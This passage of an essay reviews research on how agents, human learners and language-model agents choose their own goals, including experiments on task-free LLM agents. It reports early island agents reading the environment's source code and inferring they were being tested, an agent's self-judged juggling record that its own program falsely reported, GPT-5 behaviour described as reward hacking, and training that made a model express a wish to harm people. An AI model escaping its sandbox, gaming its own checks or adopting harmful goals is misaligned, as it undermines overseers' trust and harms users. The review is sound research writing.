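A positive $\delta_t$ means that things are going better than the agent expected. Many reinforcement learning methods already compute this error to improve their estimates. Gershman puts it where the reward would normally go:

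$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_0 + \gamma\delta_1 + \gamma^2\delta_2 + \dots\right], \quad s_0 = s.$$

Substituting the definition of $\delta_t$ gives three sums:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t = \sum_t \gamma^t R_g(s_t) + \sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \sum_t \gamma^t \hat{V}_g(s_t).$$

The expected value of the first sum is the true value $V_g(s)$ under the agent's policy. The other two contain the same terms with opposite signs, except that the last also contains the estimate for the starting state. Everything else cancels, which leaves

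$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat{V}_g(s).$$

The derivation assumes that the estimates stay bounded and that the agent holds them fixed, or nearly fixed, while it adds up the errors.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a goal lies three steps away, and the episode ends on arrival. The estimates along the path are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and, at the goal itself, 0.6. The errors are 0.07, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.40, and their discounted sum is 0.529. This equals the true value at the start, $0.9^3 = 0.729$, minus the estimate of 0.2. Changing the three later estimates would change the individual errors but not their discounted sum.

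Now let the agent choose between that goal and two others.

| Goal | True value $V$ | Estimate $\hat{V}$ | $U = V - \hat{V}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered, one step away | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Half-learned, three steps away | 0.729 | 0.2 | 0.529 |
| Unreachable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises value picks the mastered goal, because 0.9 is the largest number in its column. Nothing changes between episodes, so it picks the same goal every time. An agent that maximises $U$ picks the half-learned goal. With practice, the estimate for that goal rises towards 0.729 and $U$ falls towards zero, which gives the agent a reason to look for another goal.

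However, the agent doesn't know $V$. If it did, it could correct its estimate, and $U$ would be zero. It has to predict how wrong its estimate will be, perhaps from its errors on similar goals. Gershman recognises that the upper level must anticipate these errors, but has not yet turned the framework into a practical algorithm. He leaves open how well it would work and whether it could handle very large sets of goals.

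### Does it meet its own criteria?

Gershman wants a subjective function to lead an agent to many goals instead of a small cycle of them, and to do so efficiently, by favouring achievable goals and moving on promptly. The function should reuse calculations the agent already makes, be hard to game by self-deception, and not depend on delicate decisions about what a state description includes.

In the example above, $U$ encourages **coverage** and **efficiency** because mastered and impossible goals both score zero. Forgotten goals are a problem, however. If the agent's skill at a goal decays until $V$ is 0.3 while its estimate is still 0.9, $U$ is −0.6, so the agent avoids the goal and never discovers that it needs practice. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for measures that ignore the direction of change, which would bring the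 agent back to the goal. Gershman prefers to keep the sign because an agent attracted to both good and bad surprises may spend a lot of time where things go worse than expected. The better choice probably depends on whether bad surprises are harmful or only disappointing.

Gershman also considers a mixture of value and expected prediction error:

$$\alpha V + (1 - \alpha) U = V - (1 - \alpha)\hat{V}.$$

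The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the agent considers only $U$, to 1, where it considers only value. In the example, the agent still chooses the half-learned goal unless $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.76. But once it has mastered both reachable goals and has nothing left to learn, their scores are $0.9\alpha$ and $0.729\alpha$, so with any positive $\alpha$ it returns to the nearer one indefinitely.

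On **reuse**, the proposal does well, since agents already calculate $\delta_t$. The prediction of future errors may need extra machinery.

**Self-deception** is a danger for any agent that picks its own rewards, because it could declare every state rewarding. With a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.9, every state would be worth 10. The agent's estimates would soon reach 10 too, so $U$ would fall to zero and the trick would stop working. The opposite trick, keeping estimates too low, is harder to rule out. If the agent holds its estimate for the mastered goal at 0, that goal scores 0.9 on every visit, more than the half-learned one. Gershman replies that slowing down learning to inflate the errors will reduce value. This is plausible where the agent relies on its estimates to decide what to do, but an agent that already reaches a goal reliably loses nothing by underestimating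 its value. The defence therefore seems to work only if the part of the agent that chooses goals cannot interfere with the part that learns the estimates.

Gershman says that expected prediction error is also robust to the choice of state description, but he gives arguments only for the other four criteria. For example, a description that leaves out hunger would treat a meal before lunch and a meal after lunch as the same outcome. That could change both $V$ and $\hat{V}$, and he doesn't show that the agent would still rank its goals in the same order.

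### How people choose and invent goals

Gershman finds some support for his theory in psychology. People often prefer a rising sequence of payments to a falling one, even when the rising one pays less in total. A value maximiser should not choose the smaller total, but someone who enjoys doing better than expected might.

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues watched people choose what to practise. In an online game, 382 participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. Three of the four monster families followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random tastes that nobody could learn. After trying each family 15 times, participants made 250 guesses about whichever families they wished. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible and to expect a test, and gave the other group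 no such instructions.

The group expecting a test made 37% of its guesses on the random family, well above the 25% an even split would give. The free group made 23% of its guesses there and favoured the easiest family. Still, 52 of the 186 people in the free group mastered all three learnable families without anyone asking them to, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

Ten and colleagues modelled each person's choices using their recent success on a family and the recent change in that success. For more than 70% of participants in each group, this model fitted better than a model using either alone. Among people whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty. The difficulty-seekers increasingly chose the random family, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error turns to the noisy television.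 But the average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups and varied widely between people. The experiment supports the view that people can track their progress and that some use it well, but not the view that everyone seeks progress.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, also found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were learning faster there. When people moved on, both the progress they expected and how new a place looked influenced where they went. Other habits fit Gershman's formula less well unless the formula gives some weight to value. Molinaro and Collins review evidence that people reuse and recombine past goals and tend to return to tasks they have succeeded at.

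All of these participants chose from options they were given. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, let children add something of their own. They asked 38 four- and five-year-olds to fetch pencils or stickers, once as a favour and once as part of a game. Some pencils stood in a cup within easy reach and others hung high on the wall. The stickers lay at the centre of a spiral marked on the floor. When asked for help, 31 of the 38 children took the easy option, but in the game 25 took a harder one, such as jumping for a pencil or following the spiral.

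The children made the task harder, then went about it efficiently. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall during the game reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a roundabout route to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round five times, once putting the stickers back in the box before starting again. The experimenters had supplied the target and laid out the spiral, so most children chose a rule about how to get there. In *Explore, Exploit, Create*, Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues (2021) used a freer form of play and found that 140 adults and 19 children invented a wide variety of goals, then planned and took effortful actions to achieve them without any outside reward.

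Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals whose outcomes are less predictable and teach them more about their own abilities. That could explain the first trip round the spiral better than the fifth. Adults can be just as persistent. One of Gershman's examples is a man who held the record for visiting the most pubs, at 46,495. The last few thousand are unlikely to have been much better than he expected. As another explanation, *Because I want to* proposes that adopting a goal is immediately rewarding because you then know what to do and how to act. People would then have a reason to keep a goal even when they would be better off dropping it.

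Invented games are hard to describe as target states because they often have rules about order, timing and scoring. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, represent them as short computer programs that read a record of what a player did and return a score. They collected games people had made up, translated them into programs and built a model that writes new ones. Human judges could not tell the model's games from people's when the model drew them from regions of the program space that already contained human examples. The model can therefore produce convincing variations on the kinds of game people invent, a more modest achievement than inventing a new kind.

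## What do language-model agents do without a task?

Unlike CARL and Gershman's proposed agent, a language-model agent normally has no part that chooses goals. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and a program that carries out the commands in that text and feeds the results back to the model. A user gives the agent a task, and it stops when it judges the task finished. Several groups of researchers have run such agents without a task to see what they do.

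### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* reports an experiment by researchers at MIT on Eko, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7. They gave Eko a simulated body and put it on an island with raised platforms, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received the position of every object as text and could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Thirteen copies started from the same state and ran for 30 hours each. Every hour the researchers cleared the model's working context and restored the island, so only the files in the agent's own workspace carried over.

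The agents soon announced aims of their own. In its first hour, agent 9 tried to reach the Spire and failed. It recorded in its notes as a fact that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again from higher up and succeeded. It then stacked two cubes on the rock, climbed the stack and jumped across. Later it spelled "EKO" in 31 cubes and used the rock as a bowling ball. After throwing the ring into the ocean, it built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. Agent 1 set eight cubes in a circle and tried to hop all the way around without touching the ground.

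Spelling a name once shows no lasting tendency, so it hardly counts as a goal. Reaching the Spire more plausibly counts as one, because agent 9 kept trying after failures and changed its method. The goal was emergent, since nobody had told the agent to climb anything.

Agent 10 set itself the goal of juggling two blocks, wrote a program to do it, and was the only judge of whether it succeeded. The program reported ten successful cycles, so the agent recorded the achievement in its notes and built a "Juggler's Monument". It then tried for 50 cycles, and the program reported 50 successes in 2.4 seconds. But a single block thrown at the speed the program used takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and realised it had been grabbing each block back almost as soon as it let go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

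### How identical starts diverged

Eight of the thirteen agents reached the Spire, one of them in hour 2 and another only in hour 30. Four built towers at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and instead laid out a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It would look through its list of past figures and choose something missing, such as a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor.

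Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which is enough to make identical copies behave differently. Each agent began every session by reading its notes, so the notes could make these differences last. Agent 12 had written that jumping raised it by only about two centimetres, marked this as verified, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. The other twelve had discovered that they could get onto a platform by combining a jump with a move. Agent 9's false belief about the rock could have held it back in a similar way if it had not tried again. Agent 12's note probably helped lead it to make patterns instead of climbing, but the researchers did not test this by deleting the note.

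### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals and an hour on a fresh island for each. They compared the results with those of 13 new agents whose memory files contained only instructions. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. Eight of the 13 experienced agents (62%) built more than two five-block towers, but only two of the new ones (15%) did. Three experienced agents and more than half of the new ones failed to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest tower.

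Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. The designers had planted a rule that throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes, and almost all the agents discovered it. When the researchers deleted every mention of this rule from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals did not change.

Deleting a note could also help. Agent 7 had written, falsely, that throwing blocks was a more reliable way to stack them than placing them, and it built taller towers after this note was deleted. The researchers ran the original and edited versions five times on each goal, but they edited only three hand-picked agents. The deletions therefore show that particular notes affected what these agents could do, but they don't establish how often such notes help.

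Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump picks up the speed of the jump and goes much higher, which the designers had not known. A different AI model, GPT-5.5, had added this rule while writing the island's code. Agent 1 took 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire with its notes on the technique and 19 minutes without them.

The agents learned more with 30 hours of self-directed activity than with no experience. But no group spent those 30 hours on assigned practice, so we can't tell whether the agents learned more from pursuing their own goals than they would have from assigned ones.

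### What the researchers supplied

The model running Eko tends to stop when it has no task and nothing prompts it to continue. It often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time it received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often idled.

The researchers also gave Eko a persona file describing it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. To test how much this mattered, they ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else.

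| What the agents received | Main 13 runs | Five further runs |
|---|---|---|
| The persona file | Yes | No |
| A system prompt calling Eko "a being living in your world" | Yes | No |
| Memory files with instructions for keeping notes | Yes | Yes |
| The message to continue doing whatever it wanted | Yes | Yes |
| Hourly resets | Yes | Yes |

The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities. With five runs, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and they relied on Opus 4.7 itself to sort the agents' notes into a mostly fixed list of activities. Still, agents without the persona were evidently active too, so the persona can't be the main reason why agents act.

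The parts that stayed the same could matter more. The agent had instructions to record techniques in its memory files, to separate what it had verified from what it suspected, and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that has to keep such files has some reason to run experiments, but the researchers didn't test agents without them.

The researchers also controlled what the agents could explore. In early runs, before they isolated the agents from the rest of the computer, some agents read the island's source code or came across other runs and interacted with them. Some inferred that they were subjects of an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Isolation prevented these activities and left the agents only cubes, platforms and a ring to explore.

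### Other models without tasks

The choice of model mattered more than the persona. The researchers gave the full persona to five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both groups did much less than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. But each model ran inside a different coding assistant, which may explain some of the difference.

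The researchers also compared three Claude models over ten hours. Another model scored the agents on four features of play: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and flexible goals. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents a memory and a way to message a human operator, but no body or world. He told them in the prompt, "You have no external task and can do what you want." He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

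In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 outlined how ant colonies behave, then designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a warning scent, and then looked for bugs in its own code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and made a vaguer prediction for the following cycle. In the other seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature.

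o3 and GPT-5 carried out projects in all six of their runs, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical. Szeider set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which would tend to make runs of the same model alike. But Grok 4 produced one run of each kind, even with randomness set to zero.

The prompt also described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration" and as existing in cycles, which may have encouraged them to think about themselves. But the prompt can't explain why models that received it responded so differently. Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training, which is plausible, but he didn't test this by changing the training.

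In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent running a small model, Qwen3-4B, access to files and told it to invent its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in training data. The agent looked around its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. Sometimes it forgot to record a finished task and set itself the same one again.

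One sentence in the prompt visibly changed Qwen3-4B's behavior, while removing a persona did not clearly change Opus 4.7's. More capable models may need less encouragement, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

### Choosing among six potions

None of these experiments compared the agents with people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) did, using a game with only six possible goals. Each goal was a potion whose recipe was a fixed sequence of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 turns, the player named a potion, picked ingredients in order and learned whether the flask had filled. Some recipes shared parts, so solving one could help with another.

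The game ended with a test on every potion, which the 175 human players didn't know was coming. They also received nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort to learn them all was largely their own idea. Five models each played a text version 50 times. One of them, Centaur, was trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people.

The last column of the table gives the entropy of a player's choices, which measures how widely the player spread them. It is calculated in the same way as the entropy of a robot's time in each cell, but with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion and about 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often. All the figures are averages.

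| Player | Success during free choice | Success in the test | Chose the same potion as last time | Variety of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed that potion for the rest of the game. A player who knows one of the six recipes will score about 17% in the test, which was GPT-5's median. Molinaro and colleagues call this repetition reward hacking, which seems harsh because nobody had asked the model to learn the other recipes. Gershman's framework predicts that an agent driven only by value will return to the goal it has mastered, as GPT-5 did.

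Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is harder to explain. In all 50 runs it chose the first potion on the list most often, and it usually kept choosing that potion even though the flask stayed empty.

People varied a lot, but many worked through the potions in a regular cycle, apparently to rehearse them. They completed an average of two cycles, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 completed none in 150 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception among the models. It learned nearly every recipe and was about as likely as people to repeat a potion, although its performance varied less than theirs.

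The researchers tried several ways to increase variety. Telling GPT-5 to act as a student taking part in a study left its variety at 0.08, and asking it to reason step by step lowered the figure to 0.04. Reasoning did raise Qwen3's variety, from 0.20 to 0.73. A newer model, GPT-5.4, reached only 0.30 when it played the original game through a web browser.

A second game tested whether models would give up a goal. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time, and switching to another kind meant losing the current catch. People stuck with a choice longer than was best. GPT-5 stuck with it even longer, while Centaur switched too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those.

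Sonnet 4.5 took part in both this experiment and the island one. Here it chose one potion over and over, but as Eko it built things and made up games, though less inventively than Opus 4.7. So the variety in a model's goals isn't fixed and must depend partly on the set-up.

One likely reason is that the potion game, unlike the island, reported success or failure on every turn, so it resembles the tasks models train on. Eko also had an easily bored persona, though this seems to have made little difference, at least for Opus 4.7. Removing the feedback from the potion game or adding a score to the island would test the first explanation directly, but nobody has done either yet.

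### Are these agents curious?

An agent with a task can ignore what it finds around it, even when that would solve the task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution file in 79–81% of runs but acted on it in only 37–50%. In another set of tasks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b read about a command that would display the full solution in 97.5% of runs, but used the command in only 0.5%.

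Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for the information they expect and seldom change their plans when they find something else. Agents might also ignore a solution because using it would be cheating, but that doesn't easily explain why they ignored it more often when they also had a file-editing tool, or why more reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of it on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%.

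Training may contribute to this. A model trained on one narrow set of tasks succeeded more often on its first attempt at such tasks than a more broadly trained model, but it used the solutions less. Eko's experiments on the island are compatible with these results, because Eko had no task to keep to.

Amayuelas and colleagues give a general argument against calling such agents curious. While a language model is acting, its weights stay fixed and only the text it receives changes. In their view, it explores "stochastically", by sampling different outputs from the same system. They don't discuss the island agents, but the island evidence can be checked against their five conditions, four for investigating a given subject and one for choosing a subject.

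| Condition | Proposed test | Evidence from the island |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how the environment will respond | Score predictions made before acting | Agents stated some predictions, but nobody scored them systematically |
| Improve the predictions from what happens | Errors fall more than in an agent that did not see the results | Experienced agents did better at most tasks, but nobody measured their predictions |
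| Act in order to learn | Of two equally useful actions, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so without its curiosity signal | Some deliberate experiments, but no test of preference |
| Retain the improvement | Accuracy survives clearing the context, but not wiping the memory as well | Skills survived the hourly resets, and deleting notes removed some of them |
| Choose what to investigate | None proposed | Agents chose their own subjects within the designers' world |

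Amayuelas and colleagues allow the predictions to be written hypotheses. They count a system called WorldLLM as an example of the first four conditions, although it keeps its hypotheses in ordinary language and never changes its weights. Eko's notes could therefore qualify as predictions, even though its weights are fixed.

They accept that any language model may satisfy the first two conditions, because its predictions improve as it acts and its context fills with observations. But they argue that this improvement disappears with the context and doesn't guide the choice of actions. Eko's files largely make up for the loss of context, but memory alone isn't enough to pass their test. Voyager, an agent that stores the skills it acquires in Minecraft, fails because nothing in it selects actions for what it would learn from them.

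The case for Eko's curiosity therefore depends mainly on whether it acts in order to learn. Some episodes look very much like attempts to learn, and "stochastic" describes them poorly. After finding that a throw in mid-jump went unusually high, agent 9 reasoned that a throw made while falling should go lower than one from the ground. When it tried this, the block peaked at a height of 8.07 instead of 8.77. Another time, Eko reached a ledge that had seemed too high, so it removed one supporting block and repeated the jump to find out how high it could climb.

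However, the instructions for the memory files asked for hypotheses and for what would confirm or refute them, so Eko may have been following instructions in some of this scientific behavior. Eko could also be careless with evidence. It decided that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island's physics did not include air. Many of its pursuits, such as agent 12's long series of ground figures, probably taught it little about the island.

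Amayuelas and colleagues say that when researchers can't inspect how a system chooses its actions, they should conclude before testing that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it, not that it lacks curiosity. That conclusion fits Eko better than their broader claim that current agents only explore stochastically. A direct test would remove the request for hypotheses from the memory files, then have the agent choose between pairs of equally easy actions, one with a result already in its notes and one with a result it could not yet predict.

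## How are goals learned from other agents?

The models behind Eko and the other agents without tasks had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but an agent can also learn from other agents around it. *Social learning* is learning from the behaviour, instruction, approval or products of other agents, and it can pass on a goal in at least four ways. The learner can copy what another agent does, work out what that agent is trying to achieve, come to reward itself for things that used to earn approval, or take up a suggestion. We can test whether the learner has gained a goal of its own by moving the target or removing the other agent and seeing what the learner does next.

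### Copying moves and inferring goals

Suppose a second robot on the nine-cell floor always drives to the charger in the top-right corner while the first robot watches. The first robot can copy the second by recording which move it makes in each cell and training a policy to predict those moves. The first robot will then reach the charger too. But if someone moves the charger to the top-left corner, the first robot will still drive to the top-right, because it has learned only which move to make in each cell, not the second robot's goal of reaching the charger.

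But if the charger's position varies across the examples and the policy's input includes it, the easiest way to predict the second robot's moves is to track the charger. The copier will then reach the charger wherever it is, so it has acquired the goal.

A learner can also treat the moves as evidence about what the other robot wants. If the second robot makes move $a_i$ in state $s_i$, the probability that it is pursuing goal $g$ is

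$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto P(g) \prod_{i} P(a_i \mid s_i, g).$$

Say the second robot starts in the middle of the bottom row and is equally likely to want the charger in the top-right corner or a ramp in the top-left. The observer assumes that a robot moves closer to its goal 90% of the time. When two moves would do so, each has a probability of 45%, and the other two have a probability of 5% each. The second robot first goes up, which is equally likely under either goal, so the observer learns nothing about which one it wants. Then it goes right, which has a probability of 45% if it wants the charger and 5% if it wants the ramp. The observer can now be 90% sure that it wants the charger.

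The first robot can work out the second robot's goal without adopting it. It could head for the charger as well, keep out of the way or try to get there first, depending on the goals and drives it already has.

Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, review evidence that children make inferences of this kind, considering how much effort an action takes and whether the person doing it is trying to teach them. Three of the autotelic agents they examined could learn from a partner, but none of the three could learn by watching others or recognise a signal meant to teach.

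### Internalising approval

A child whose parents praise tidiness may stay tidy after leaving home, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner unlearns a behaviour once the reward for it stops. *Internalisation* is the process by which an agent comes to sustain on its own behaviour that at first depended on others' feedback. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a simple model of this process in *Value Internalization*.

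The learner moves around a five-by-five grid that contains three obstacles and a green square. Each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and turning on the spot carries none. A simulated caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, and nothing else in the grid is rewarding. Ignoring the small discount for delay, the total reward for reaching a square four steps away is 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver is present and −0.18 once the caregiver has gone.

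The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. The ordinary learner kept learning, and its performance quickly fell to zero, because the best policy without a caregiver is to stay put.

A second learner had an extra network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. When the caregiver was absent, this network supplied the reward:

$$U = R_e + P R_s + (1 - P) R_i.$$

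$R_e$ is the reward from the environment, here only a penalty for moving, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward, and $R_i$ is the network's prediction of $R_s$. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver never left.

Switching off learning when the caregiver leaves would also preserve the behaviour. To show what an internal reward adds, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners in grids with one obstacle and then tested them in grids with five. Learners whose learning was switched off did fairly well. Learners that kept practising on their internal reward did significantly better, and about as well as learners that still had a caregiver. The internal reward can remain accurate where the policy fails, because it only has to detect when a move reaches the square, while the policy has to get a whole sequence of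 moves right.

The internal reward can also be wrong. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached fewer green squares. It had found loops that its faulty network rewarded. Because more practice made this learner worse by the caregiver's standard, an agent with a poorly internalised goal might do less harm if it stopped learning. More feedback reduces the problem. In these grids, each doubling cut the network's error about tenfold.

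In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a different agent reached the green square. A boulder blocked that agent's way, and only the learner could move it. The learner with the internal network kept clearing the path after the caregiver left, while the one without it stopped.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a real caregiver might praise the child as soon as the boulder is out of the way. A learner that takes such praise literally will conclude that moving boulders is the goal, and may keep moving them when nobody needs to get past. To avoid this, the learner would have to work out why the caregiver approved, which means combining internalisation with inference about goals.

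The learner still tries to reach the green square after the other agent is taken away. But the goal's content came entirely from the caregiver, whose reward rule the researchers wrote. So a goal can be the learner's own, in the sense that the learner sustains it, even though someone else specified it.

Developers train language models in a similar way, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the model. But developers usually release the model without the second network and keep the model's weights fixed, so a released model is more like the learners that could no longer change.

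### Taking up suggestions

Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent deciding everything for itself would be useless to people and perhaps dangerous. They propose *teachable* autotelic agents, which choose their own goals but let a partner influence the choice.

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that controls a simulated robot arm with five blocks in front of it. For each pair of blocks, the agent registers whether they are close together, whether the first is above the second, and whether the second is above the first. The ten pairs give 30 yes-or-no answers, and a goal is one complete set of these answers. About 70,000 sets are physically possible.

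The robot's partner is a program with a map of the arrangements and a record of which ones the robot has already produced. It first suggests a familiar arrangement that is a single block away from an unfamiliar one. If the robot succeeds, the partner suggests the unfamiliar one. The partner never shows the robot how to move. If the robot fails to produce the unfamiliar arrangement, the robot stores the pair of suggestions and can try them again on its own.

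Without a partner, the robot never discovered stacks of four or five blocks. It found some other arrangements by itself, such as two separate stacks of two, but couldn't master them until the partner began suggesting them. With suggestions in just 0.2% of episodes, it mastered all eleven kinds of arrangement in the test. A robot that chose what to practise by its own learning progress did better than one that chose at random, but it still didn't master all eleven, because only a partner could suggest goals the robot hadn't already come across.

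Akakzia and colleagues use the word "internalisation" for the way the robot rehearses suggested goals it failed to reach. When only 0.2% of episodes were social, robots that couldn't rehearse struggled. But this robot already rewarded itself for reaching any goal it attempted, so the partner only had to add goals to its list. The suggested goals become the robot's own in the sense that it keeps practising them after the partner stops making suggestions. The designers made it willing to try whatever the partner suggests.

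A partner can also shape an agent's goals by naming them only after the agent has reached them. In *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an agent explored a kitchen described in text, where the hardest goals involved freezing or boiling water. At the end of each episode, a simulated peer named any goals of interest that the agent had reached, including any it had not been aiming for. The agent added these to the list from which it chose later goals, so its list gradually came to match the peer's.

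| How the agent got its goals | What the peer named afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chose from those it had reached | Relevant goals it had reached | 72 |
| Assigned from a list of 14 real goals and 100 impossible ones | Relevant goals it had reached | 68 |
| Assigned from the peer's list | Nothing | 4 |
| Chose from those it had reached | Everything it had reached | 0 |

The scores varied a lot from run to run, so the gap between 72 and 68 means little, but the other gaps are too large to dismiss. In this kitchen, what the peer chose to mention mattered far more than what the agent was trying to do. An agent that spent most of its time on impossible goals, such as finding a substance with a made-up name, learned nearly as much as one that chose its own goals, provided the peer told it what it had achieved along the way. The agent with the unselective peer collected about 50,000 goals,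 many of them trivial facts about which container was inside which, and hardly ever practised the ones in the test.

### Imagining goals through language

Most autotelic agents of that period drew on the work of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children develop by acting on the physical world. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) drew instead on Lev Vygotsky, who argued that higher mental abilities first appear in interactions between people. A parent talks a child through a task, the child later talks itself through similar tasks aloud, and eventually the speech becomes silent. The children who named their goals while playing Crafter would be at the second of these stages.

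Colas and colleagues propose that artificial agents should develop in the same way. An agent would first learn to use what others say to it, including descriptions, advice and explanations. It would then learn to produce such speech for itself, so it could plan and set goals without guidance from others. Their main example of an agent that sets its own goals is IMAGINE, which creates new goals by recombining the words of familiar ones.

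Language lets an agent imagine goals beyond its own experience, but those goals still reflect the categories of the people who taught it the words. If a partner always describes objects by colour, the agent will imagine new goals about colour and probably none about weight. Colas and colleagues recognise that IMAGINE passes on cultural biases in this way, and that culture can narrow a search as well as guide it. Their example is astronomy, where cultural support for an Earth-centred universe delayed acceptance of a better model.

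They also suggested that agents could use large language models as imperfect models of human culture, for instance to think of creative goals. Agents such as Eko now start with a language model, and some of these agents' goals clearly come from the model's training text, like the programming exercises that Nachkov and colleagues' agent set itself.

### Characters in human text

A language model's first and longest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Prediction is a form of copying, but the writers and characters in the collection want different things, so predicting well also requires inferring their goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. When a pretrained model continued the story,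 it had David write a lukewarm reference.

A model can write about David's ambition without sharing it. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic suggest how a character's goals could still come to direct an AI system's behavior. Pretraining teaches the model to portray many characters. *Post-training*, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Because the model plays the Assistant in nearly every conversation, that character's goals show up across many situations.

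Some of the evidence comes from training that generalises in odd ways. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues review, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The results make sense if training changes the model's estimate of what kind of character it is playing, since someone who secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious, while someone who writes it on request may just be following instructions.

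Other evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strengthened when narrow training made the model broadly harmful, and they could increase or reduce the harmful behaviour by adjusting it. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined four traits, including "evil", in 17 snapshots of the open model OLMo-3 7B from its pretraining. The internal directions that steer the model towards these traits appeared early and remained stable, so post-training did not have to create them.

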